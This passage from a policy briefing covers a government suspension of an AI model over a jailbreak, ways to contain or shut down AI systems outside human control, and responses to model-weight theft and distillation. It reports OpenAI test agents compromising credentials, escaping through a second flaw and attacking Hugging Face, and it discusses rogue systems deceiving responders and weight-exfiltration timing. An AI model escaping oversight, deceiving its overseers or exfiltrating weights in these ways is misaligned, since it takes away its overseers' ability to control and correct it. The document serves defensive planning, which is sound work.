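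The other scores depend more on interpretation. A method that only finds flaws is narrow in the kinds of task it covers, but broad if it works on any program. Anthropic tried to play down the jailbreak in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describing the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. This description makes the method sound harmless but also easy to use, and publishing it probably made the method easier to find.

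The draft also needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose officials score each criterion from 0 to 3, and a jailbreak is trivial to use and widely available online but gives people nothing new. It might score 0 for capability gain, 1 for breadth and 3 for each of the other two. Adding these gives 7 out of 12, which looks moderately serious. Multiplying them gives 0, which is more sensible because an attacker gains nothing from using the jailbreak.

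For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A government would want to act well before that point, so it would need a lower threshold of its own and testers who could score a jailbreak without relying on the developer.

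### Stopping first and judging later

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the case for acting before the technical facts are clear. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, it is safer to stop access at once and assess the technical evidence afterwards. The developer can switch a closed model back on if the order proves mistaken, while the harm from an attack on a hospital could not be undone. Waiting three days for test results would be a poor choice if a serious jailbreak were spreading that weekend.

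Anthropic pointed out that every leading model has some jailbreaks. If any single jailbreak justified a shutdown, companies could hardly release new models. Loveless acknowledges that this raises questions about how serious a flaw must be, who decides, and on what evidence. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

The argument for stopping first is persuasive for a shutdown of a few days, but it can't justify one of 18 days. Officials could have checked Anthropic's comparison over the first weekend, but the models stayed off while the company made repairs and one agency after another approved them. An order that lapsed after 72 hours unless testers confirmed a serious danger would have given most of the protection with much less disruption.

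The shutdown was fast because Anthropic controlled the models and complied the same evening. The government's letter would have achieved little if the models had been open-weight, or if the company had refused and gone to court. The quick shutdown also doesn't prove that the government prevented any harm. Nobody has publicly linked an attack to Fable 5's three days online, but few attackers may have had time to learn the method.

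### A blunt order and its side effects

The directive restricted access by foreign nationals, but Lutnick wanted the models offline altogether. When Amodei called him that night to say the order would have that effect, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, an official told Axios. Americans therefore lost access too, as did organisations using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own software. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reported that Moussouris called the decision an "own goal" for national security.

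Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed online, although both could reproduce what Amazon had found. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. That reasoning makes sense if the jailbreak gave access to abilities unique to Mythos. Otherwise, the order removed a model that hundreds of millions of people could use and left the same hacking help available elsewhere.

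A narrower order might have required Anthropic to send every security-related request to Opus 4.8 while the tests continued, and to suspend only the Mythos customers whom officials distrusted. Fable 5 could already redirect requests. To issue such an order, someone in government would have had to know that on Friday afternoon and explain the suspected flaw in enough detail for Anthropic's engineers to act. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence by that night.

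The order may also make companies less willing to report flaws to the government. Amazon reported a possible flaw, and within about a day the government had forced Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion, to withdraw its best product. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched". The next company to find a jailbreak may tell only the developer, or ask its lawyers first. Officials could reduce this reluctance by telling companies in advance what happens after a report and how quickly testers will check it.

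The order was harder to trust because the administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns had driven the order. Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Christopher Padilla, an export-control official under President George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". A short technical finding published on the day of the order, even with the dangerous details removed, would have given sceptics something to check.

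### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

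Anthropic's own announcement contained four more detailed commitments:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. They will also be able to test the safeguards, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- The company will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials and share new safeguards for independent testing.
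- It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic is also creating a team to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock.

Earlier access might not have changed much in June, since by Anthropic's account the government had already tested Fable 5 before its release. Notification could have made more difference, because Amazon had told Anthropic about its finding before the order. Under the new commitment, Anthropic could have sent officials that report and its own comparison of other models, which would have given them something to test on Friday morning. But Anthropic promises only to act "quickly" and sets no deadline in hours, and the commitments do not bind other developers. In early July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6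 was on hold while the company held daily technical talks with officials about its release. OpenAI had no visibility into the discussions between Anthropic and the White House.

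## How could an AI system outside human control be contained or shut down?

Anthropic was able to take Fable 5 offline less than five hours after the government's letter arrived because it still controlled the model. Officials can't count on a developer having that control if an AI system is acting on its own. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an off switch works only if people notice the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and interrupt it without causing something worse.

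How hard it is to contain or shut down an AI system depends mainly on where it is running. Even an ordinary commercial model runs in several data centres at once, as Vox points out, so responders may have to stop many machines in different places. The times below are rough estimates for a government that already knows whom to call.

| Where the system runs | Who can act | What they would switch off | Likely time | What an adviser must know first |
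|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The developer's engineers | The agent and its passwords, then the whole model | Minutes for one agent, hours for the whole model | Whether the agent has reached anything outside the company |
| Rented cloud machines | The cloud company | Accounts, running machines and saved copies | An hour per account, plus a day or more to find the accounts | Which companies and countries are involved, and who else depends on the machines |
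| Machines nobody has identified | Network operators, device owners and foreign governments | Individual machines as people find them, or network links | Weeks, or never | How much harm the system can do from those machines |

### On the developer's own servers

If engineers know which agent is misbehaving, they can take away its tools, cancel its passwords or stop it within minutes. Otherwise, they may have to stop every agent that uses the same model. The government's adviser can't take these steps but can ask whether the company has stopped enough agents.

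OpenAI tried some of the milder measures a week before the Hugging Face attack. Willison (2026) reconstructed the events from a talk by the company in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Agents had been leaving messages for one another in an internal software store, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the credentials the agents had compromised, deleted the messages and repaired the flaw they had used. A week later, agents got out through a different flaw in the same store, according to OpenAI's technical report.

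An adviser who hears that engineers have fixed a flaw should therefore ask whether the agents are still running and what would stop them if there is a second flaw. Pausing the runs until somebody understood the outage might well have prevented the attack, though it would have delayed some research.

Advisers should also ask which safeguards were on. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the company had disabled some safeguards for the test. It now wants its controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack to work independently, so that if one fails, the others still work.

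### On rented cloud machines

A cloud company can suspend an account without understanding the AI system that is using it. But the company has to know which account to suspend, which it may learn from the developer's logs or an unexpected bill. Engineers also have to look for saved copies of the account's machines and turn off any setting that automatically replaces a machine when it stops.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider shutdown relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about advanced AI, so they have no obvious reason to understate the difficulty. They found no technological obstacle to inspecting data centres or restricting what runs in them. Chips that securely report their own location would be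 faster to find, but they gave this technology their lowest readiness rating. Their ratings are preliminary estimates.

Barnett and colleagues also suggest strict identity checks by cloud companies, online banks and freelance-work sites. These checks, which have to be in place before the emergency, would make it harder for an AI system to acquire money and more computers.

Finding the right people is likely to cause the delay, as it did with OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach. A cloud company in another country may also want proof that a request to suspend a customer is genuine, so officials should agree in advance how to provide it.

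### On machines nobody has identified

If a system has spread to personal computers or other scattered devices, no single company can stop it. Network operators would have to look for its traffic, and owners would have to disconnect and clean their machines. Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking it down could be effectively impossible and are unsure whether shutting it down would be technically feasible.

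A model as large as Kimi K3 may be easier to contain because few homes or small offices have servers that can run it. Officials could start with the companies that own or rent out such machines. A smaller model could run in many more places, so an adviser needs to find out early which model is involved.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which RAND researchers put a problem like this to 50 people. Seventeen were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators traced it to AI agents that were spreading around the world.

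In all four exercises, participants wanted to shut down the infected systems but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, which infrastructure to unplug first, or what the disruption would do to the public. Some suggested physical shutdown switches, since an attacker might already control the software. Others worried that putting such switches in many networked products could create security and civil-rights problems.

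Participants also wanted different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. But they identified some steps that made sense in every case, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. A government can prepare those steps without knowing who or what will attack it.

### From limiting permissions to cutting networks

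Responders have six main measures, which run roughly from mild to drastic.

| Measure | What it does | Collateral damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit permissions | Removes the agent's access to the web, money or files | The agent's work stops, and other agents with the same settings may fail | The agent keeps running |
| Revoke credentials | Cancels the passwords and keys it has used | Other programs that share those keys stop working | Responders may not know about every key |
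| Stop the service | Shuts down every copy the developer runs | All customers lose the model, including any hospitals or security teams that use it | Copies elsewhere keep running |
| Isolate a data centre | Cuts its outside connections but leaves the machines on | Everyone else who uses the building's computers loses access | Staff may overlook a connection |
| Cut power | Stops every machine in the building | The same outages, plus lost data and a slow restart | Staff must also switch off batteries and generators |
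| Restrict networks | Blocks traffic across a region or country | Payments, deliveries, hospitals and emergency services suffer | Machines can keep running without the network |

A victim can revoke credentials without knowing who is attacking. According to Willison, Hugging Face had already revoked credentials by the time OpenAI asked it to.

The scale of a measure can matter more than its place in the table. Cutting power to one research data centre might inconvenience a few hundred engineers, while withdrawing a popular model affects millions of people. Advisers should describe each option by what would stop working and for whom. They also need to know who depends on the model and who depends on the data centre that runs it, because a hospital may use the model and also store its records in that data centre.

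Responders should usually try the mildest measure that could work, but set a time limit for it. For example, they might revoke an agent's credentials and agree to isolate the data centre if the agent is still active after 20 minutes. Without a limit, people can easily spend a night trying one small fix after another while the agent keeps working.

### Stopping fast without losing the evidence

Cutting a machine's power is often the quickest way to stop it, but this erases its working memory. That memory may include the agent's current instructions, the keys it was using and the addresses of other machines it had contacted, which investigators need to find any remaining copies of the agent. Deleting an agent's messages can also destroy such evidence, unless somebody has copied them first.

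Copying two terabytes of memory from one server over a ten-gigabit connection takes investigators about 27 minutes. Copying the same amount from each of a hundred servers that share the connection takes about 44 hours, which is longer than any minister would wait while an agent was attacking a power company.

Isolating the machines first resolves much of this conflict. Once engineers cut the outside connections, the agent can no longer reach new victims, and the machines still hold the evidence. Investigators can then copy a few of the most informative servers and switch off the rest. If isolation fails or would take too long, and people are in danger, responders should cut the power and accept the loss of evidence.

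Any logs on separate machines should survive either way. A government may also want a copy of the model. In the exercises that Smith and colleagues ran, participants wanted to capture copies of the rogue system to understand the threat and design countermeasures. Officials would need a secure, disconnected laboratory for such a copy, and they can't build one during the emergency.

### Containing a system, then removing it

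In RAND's 2025 study of loss-of-control emergencies, Somani and colleagues cover response only in general terms. They consider ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential but possibly insufficient. They want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures and research better ones. Only one of their five recommendations on containment and mitigation is for governments alone, and it concerns protecting weights and algorithms from theft. A government that followed this advice would still depend on the developer to stop the system. That is reasonable while the system is on the developer's servers, but it leaves a large gap if the system has spread beyond them.

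*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers only catastrophic cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, no response plan will help, so only work done beforehand is useful. If it is extremely costly, Gruetzemacher recommends containing the system, neutralising the threat and then recovering.

Gruetzemacher recommends different kinds of containment for accidents and for adversarial systems. An accident might involve many AI agents competing for electricity or money faster than people can follow. Breaking the connections between the agents stops the problem, so he recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" that are easy to reset, like the rules that halt a stock market during a crash. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should disconnect the system by default.

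An adversarial system intentionally works against human control and adapts to what responders do. Resetting quickly would give it another chance, so officials should escalate in steps, get approval from more senior people at each step, and keep every measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

Gruetzemacher then sorts containment into three classes by cost:

- **Class 0** measures disrupt one data centre at most. They include closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and automatic off switches.
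- **Class 1** measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions, disrupting networks or disabling robots.
- **Class 2** measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power across a wide area. They could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

A sensible starting point is that officials should use a class of measures only when the incident would cause at least roughly as much damage as the measures, but a minister also has to consider how likely the damage is and how likely the measures are to prevent it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent will cause £2 billion of damage, and isolating a data centre for a day would cost £50 million and have an even chance of preventing it. Isolation is worthwhile because the expected saving is 0.1 × 0.5 × £2 billion, or £100 million, which exceeds the cost. A regional network shutdown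 that cost £1 billion would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to work, because the expected saving would be only £200 million.

Gruetzemacher expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An incident that spreads beyond one data centre would probably involve copies of the system in many places, so shutting down two or three data centres is unlikely to be enough. If he is right, the easier options may disappear suddenly, which makes the first few hours, while the system is still confined to a single site, more important.

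The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it could be to apply Gruetzemacher's distinction between accidents and adversaries. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests they aimed to overthrow human control. But they found a new way out after OpenAI had repaired a flaw, as an adversary would. It may be safer for responders to classify a system by what it does when they block it, since establishing its motives could take weeks. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how officials would tell accidents from adversaries. He also leaves out how they would detect and verify an incident, and says little about international coordination.

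**Threat neutralisation** means removing the danger before anyone relaxes containment. If officials reconnect the network while a copy of the system remains, they will have to contain it again. After an accident, they may only need to disable the mechanism the agents used to coordinate, then restart the machines in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them.

An adversarial system is harder to remove because it may still be running in confinement and may try to deceive or persuade the people dealing with it. The surest remedy is to leave some measures in place indefinitely or replace the affected hardware. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would accept either unless the incident had already caused enormous harm. A minister would probably have to restore services without being certain that the system was gone, and should start with the ones people need most.

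**Resilience** is work done in advance to keep containment possible and make the response less harmful. To keep containment possible, robots could need regular authorisation from equipment that people control, for example, and power stations could have physical off switches that nobody can override remotely. Backup power and reserves of food and medicine would reduce the harm from the response. Leaders will be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they know hospitals can cope with it.

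Gruetzemacher calls these measures politically easier than slowing AI development. That is plausible for food reserves and backup power, but securing all critical infrastructure against a superhuman attacker would be a vast project, and he admits it is unclear who could manage it. He relies partly on RAND research suggesting that physical and mathematical limits would constrain even a superintelligent system. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* calls that research optimistic. It points out that if such defences worked, even open-weight AI would no longer threaten human survival, which is a very strong conclusion to draw from defences that nobody has built.

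### Could anyone stop a rogue AI worldwide?

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last-resort options that might have global reach and that the United States might be able to use alone at short notice. People who discuss rogue AI sometimes assume that governments could shut down the internet or destroy the computers, and Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at RAND, told Vox that they "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". For his analysis, he assumed that the AI was spreading worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He then listed what would have to be true for each option to work and judged how likely that was.

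**Electromagnetic pulse.** The United States would detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. It would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

Even then, the pulse might leave its main target, large data centres, working while it destroyed the power grid that people need to survive and respond. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

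**Internet shutdown.** Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- The government could interfere with the system that directs traffic between networks. It would need control of nearly all the largest network companies at the same moment, and most of them are probably outside the United States.
- It could shut down the central servers of the domain name system, the internet's address book. This looks more feasible because nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI might not need the address book at all.
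- It could disconnect the physical hubs and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 hubs and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest hubs and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through.

All three would severely disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services. They would only slow or contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

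**AI tools.** One proposed tool, "digital vermin", would spread to the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their computing power. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find and delete the rogue system. The hunter would have an advantage if governments gave it whole data centres to run on. But it might need as much independence as the system it was hunting, and people could lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they are highly speculative. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, would use such tools mainly after containment, because they can't immediately cut a rogue system off from power or networks.

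These options look poor because each depends on several doubtful assumptions. Vermeer suggests combining them but warns that even this might fail. He concludes that prevention is essential and that countries need to plan together beforehand. His study is exploratory and didn't test any of the options, so its estimates are rough, but the main difficulties, such as the number of cables and the risk of nuclear retaliation, don't depend on precise figures.

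His pessimism applies only to a system that has already spread around the world. He deliberately excluded local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and wrote that authorities would probably prefer them to a pulse if they could identify specific targets. An adviser should therefore establish whether the system has actually spread worldwide, or whether the search for it is incomplete, before a minister considers any global measure.

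### Is this too speculative to plan for?

Sceptics can point out that no AI system has escaped human control on anything like the scale in Vermeer's scenario. The scenario assumes a system that can survive without human maintainers, which goes far beyond anything in the public record. Officials who plan for this scenario have less time to prepare for ordinary cyberattacks and floods, and a government with a dramatic shutdown plan might use it too soon.

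A milder case of an AI system outside human control has already occurred in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". Responders had to trace an unknown agent, cancel its credentials and work out whose it was, as they would in a worse case. They did not need to shut down a network or a power grid, so the attack is much better evidence for preparing the milder measures than for preparing such shutdowns.

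Smith and colleagues argue that uncertainty makes contingency planning more useful. They expect American policy to develop largely in response to crises, because nobody knows what form the dangers will take, and they argue that officials will respond better if they have already thought about their options.

Governments are also starting to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note that California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice require developers to assess and reduce loss-of-control threats. A Chinese AI safety framework also recognises these threats, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The concern is therefore widespread, though including a scenario in law doesn't make it more likely.

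Much of the preparation would be useful even if no AI ever escaped. Hospitals need backup power for storms, and cloud companies need to know how to isolate a data centre after a criminal attack. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, wants resilience and risk management to be central to national AI strategy.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to spend heavily on electromagnetic pulses or a global internet shutdown, which probably wouldn't work anyway, but it is a weak reason not to prepare to act at a single site. A government could ask a cloud company to disconnect one test facility, then measure how long that takes and see which services fail. The exercise might take an afternoon, and the results would be just as useful against ransomware.

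## What can a government do once model weights are stolen or published?

Once thieves have copied a model's weights, or a company has published them, officials can't recall the model. Disconnecting a data centre doesn't affect copies that other people hold. Officials can try to limit who runs the model and on how many machines, and they can help likely victims prepare for what it can do.

### How long does it take to copy a model?

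A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The copying time is that size divided by the connection speed.

| Connection speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A thief who starts copying the weights at 6 pm on a Friday over a 100-megabit connection finishes on Saturday afternoon. A security team that reads its logs on Monday can only confirm the loss. At one gigabit, an alert that takes three hours to reach someone arrives after the copying is finished. The alarm therefore has to be automatic, and the person on duty needs permission to cut the connection without a manager's approval. No government could respond fast enough to do this for the developer.

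Real thefts are usually harder. The thief has to break in and reach an unencrypted copy, and sending out a terabyte of data tends to attract attention. Developers can also limit how much data their servers send out, as Anthropic does, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026. A careful thief might therefore send the data slowly to avoid detection.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model of the thief's risk of being caught. If the defender has the same chance p of noticing each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a thief limited to one megabit per second has about a 39% chance of finishing the 93-day copy. Compressing the file to a tenth of its size would shorten the copy to nine days and raise that chance to 91%.

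Brown and colleagues found that compression could cut the time needed to steal model weights from months to days. They ran their main experiments on small models, so the figures for the largest ones are extrapolations. Even so, a developer shouldn't rely only on limiting transfer speed. A limit also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive, a case their analysis doesn't cover. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a model's answers for signs that someone is hiding stolen data in them.

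### How well do developers protect their weights?

In Wasil and colleagues' 2024 theft scenario, an American developer has invested heavily in security. Only a moderate number of researchers and executives can reach the weights, and outsiders occasionally test the defences. A foreign power steals the model anyway, probably with an employee's help. American intelligence agencies had seen signs that foreign governments knew about the model and might be planning an attack, so officials had one last chance to prevent the theft. They could have ordered a lockdown of the data centre, put diplomatic pressure on the suspected attacker, or disrupted its hacking operations.

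That year, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND set out five levels of security for model weights. Level 1 stops amateurs, and Level 3 stops most criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 stops most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and Level 5 might withstand their top-priority ones. Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

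*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly Level 3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most were finishing Level 2 and moving into Level 3. Both estimates are informal, but if they are about right, a determined intelligence service could probably still break into the developers' systems.

In April 2026, on the day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to a few selected organisations, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model. Anthropic could cut the group off because it still ran the model itself. It could not have done so if the group had taken the weights.

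### The first days after a theft

Investigators first have to establish which files the thief copied and whether the copy was complete. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one, so a developer that cut the connection halfway may have prevented most of the harm. Investigators also need to know which version was taken, because developers keep versions for research that have no safeguards for a thief to remove.

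The thief may also have taken research notes and code. A later RAND report found that the ideas behind a model are harder to protect than its weights because the ideas are spread across an organisation. A thief with both the weights and the ideas could run the stolen model and might be able to build a better one.

Officials then need an estimate of what the thief can do with the model. The developer should already have test results, which makes this quicker than evaluating an unfamiliar model. Results from tests run with the safeguards on are of little use, however. The estimate should also allow for extra training, since the thief can retrain the model in private indefinitely.

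The government should send warnings even before investigators know who stole the model. If the model is good at hacking, the government should alert hospitals, power companies and the makers of widely used software. If it is good at biology, companies that sell synthetic DNA need to tighten their screening. Other AI developers should be warned too, because they may have the same weakness that let the thief in. The thief will learn from a public warning that the theft has been noticed, so officials might start with private calls and go public a few days later.

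The developer can give defenders access to the stolen model, which is more useful than a warning. Anthropic already lets approved organisations use Mythos for defensive work, and after a theft it could quickly approve many more. Those organisations could then search their own systems for the weaknesses the thief's copy would find.

Attribution largely determines what else is worth trying. If an employee copied the weights to a rented server, police and the cloud company might seize the only copy before a buyer downloads it. A government has a real chance of undoing only this kind of theft, and that chance may last only hours. If nobody knows where the copy went, a forensic watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the weights, could help identify it if it turns up later. Brown and colleagues found watermarks cheap and reasonably robust, but they show where a copy came from, not necessarily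 who stole it.

Police can't arrest a foreign intelligence service, and a government that has stolen a valuable model is unlikely to delete it because another government complains. Diplomats might still persuade it to guard the weights well, keep them away from criminals and avoid publishing them. It has its own reasons to agree, because a published copy could help people attack it too. China, for example, proposed export controls in October 2026 that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The draft cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and core government systems.

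### Can chip controls limit the damage?

A one-terabyte model barely fits in the memory of a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, so the thief would want two such servers to leave room for the model's working data. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the sixteen chips would cost about $1,150 a day. A criminal gang could afford that, and export rules are unlikely to keep sixteen chips away from a foreign intelligence service.

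Chip controls matter more when the thief wants to use the model at scale. Suppose two servers can run 50 hacking agents at once. Running 10,000 agents would then take 400 servers, or 3,200 chips. Training a successor could take tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Buying or renting that many unnoticed is much harder, so chip controls can limit how many targets the thief attacks at once and how fast it improves on the stolen model.

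Cloud companies can help within days by checking the identity of new customers who suddenly rent many large servers. They can also search their own storage for exact copies of the stolen files, though a thief can defeat that check by changing a few weights. Export controls work more slowly because they affect the chips a country will buy next year and do little about those it already has.

Chips also get past export controls. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot AI had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite American controls, The Decoder reported. New controls might also end the talks in which diplomats were asking the thief to keep the weights secure. A minister should therefore rely on warnings and repairs to limit harm over the next week, and treat chip controls as a way to limit it over the next year.

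### Distillation is not theft of weights

Distillation means sending a stronger model a huge number of questions and training another model on its answers. Officials could easily confuse this with weight theft, especially when politicians describe both as stealing AI, but the two require different responses.

| | Theft of weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the other side gets | The model itself | Answers for training another model, which usually performs worse than the original |
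| How long it takes | Hours to months | Usually months, including the training |
| What the developer can still do | Help defenders, but not stop the copy | Close accounts and limit requests |
| Safeguards | The thief can remove them | The new model has only those its builder adds |

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Moonshot, for example, allegedly extracted millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, starting in mid-2025. The agencies say the companies hid their identities with fraudulent accounts and resellers, and that their operators switched automatically to another route when a developer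 blocked one.

These accusations are about harvesting models' answers, not copying their weights. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). They object to the coordinated extraction, the misuse of accounts and the evasion of developers' controls. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which means that Beijing probably knew about them, but not necessarily that it ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

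The American response has been slow and diplomatic. In spring 2026 a State Department cable asked American diplomats worldwide to raise the issue with their foreign counterparts, TechRadar reported. The September advisory recommends better detection and more intelligence sharing between companies. It also suggests that developers subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, without telling them. That could be dangerous in an emergency, because a hospital's security team sending thousands of odd-looking requests might be mistaken for a distiller and receive worse answers without knowing it.

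Distillation can still spread dangerous abilities. Kratsios warned in April that it can strip away a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Decoder suggests that hacking skill may transfer less easily. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a distiller would collect few examples of them. That might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks in July but completed none of the 41 exploits in the British and American test. By October, however, Moonshot had a model that was much better at hacking, and it attributed the improvement to its own training.

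### When a developer publishes a dangerous model

After an open release, there is no thief to find, and the developer may have broken no law. The government can ask the developer and hosting sites to take the files down. Speed matters because the best-equipped users could download a model as large as Kimi K3 within an hour. A takedown later that day would mostly affect people with slower connections or less determination, though some of them could also do harm.

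Hosts can find exact reposted copies of a model by comparing cryptographic hashes. The hashes will not match if someone alters the model even slightly before posting it, and a host in another country may ignore a removal request. A dramatic takedown also draws attention to the model. Officials should probably request removal only when they have good evidence of danger, and then ask every large host at the same time.

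A government may do better to act through the companies that run the model for others. Few people own servers that can hold a model as large as K3, so most would pay a company to run it. Such a company can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts, much as a closed developer does. Officials could send all the main hosting companies the same list of dangerous requests to block. This wouldn't affect anyone with their own servers, and it would hardly work for a small model that runs on an ordinary computer.

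Defenders benefit most from a head start. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights up to eleven days after it launched the model on its own service. In that time, software companies could have used the model to find flaws in their products before attackers had an unrestricted copy. Governments can ask developers to extend this interval when a test goes badly. But defenders also have to install the fixes. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026, so a hospital that updates its software once a month would still be exposed.

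### Kimi K3.1 Pro

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot tried to make its next model safer before publishing it. But anyone can train refusals out of a downloaded model, so a developer has more reason to limit what the model knows.

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It had noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during the later stages of training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company removed both and kept the general coding work.

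Moonshot then tested the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
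| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3, which would otherwise have been 57.2 percentage points. Most of the remaining improvement apparently comes from general coding skill, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a coding model. Someone with the weights could also restore some of the missing material through further training.

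Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a sensible way to judge how much one release adds. DeepSeek's open model already scored higher, so withholding K3.1 Pro would have kept little from attackers. But the same rule allows every developer to publish models as capable as the closed ones sold three months earlier, so the hacking ability that people can download keeps rising. It also assumes that three months were enough for defenders to prepare.

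The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is more useful to officials than the promise. They could ask every developer for the same figures before a release and have their own testers repeat the comparison. Moonshot's schedule gave them up to 12 days between the announcement and the release of the weights.

### What open weights are good for

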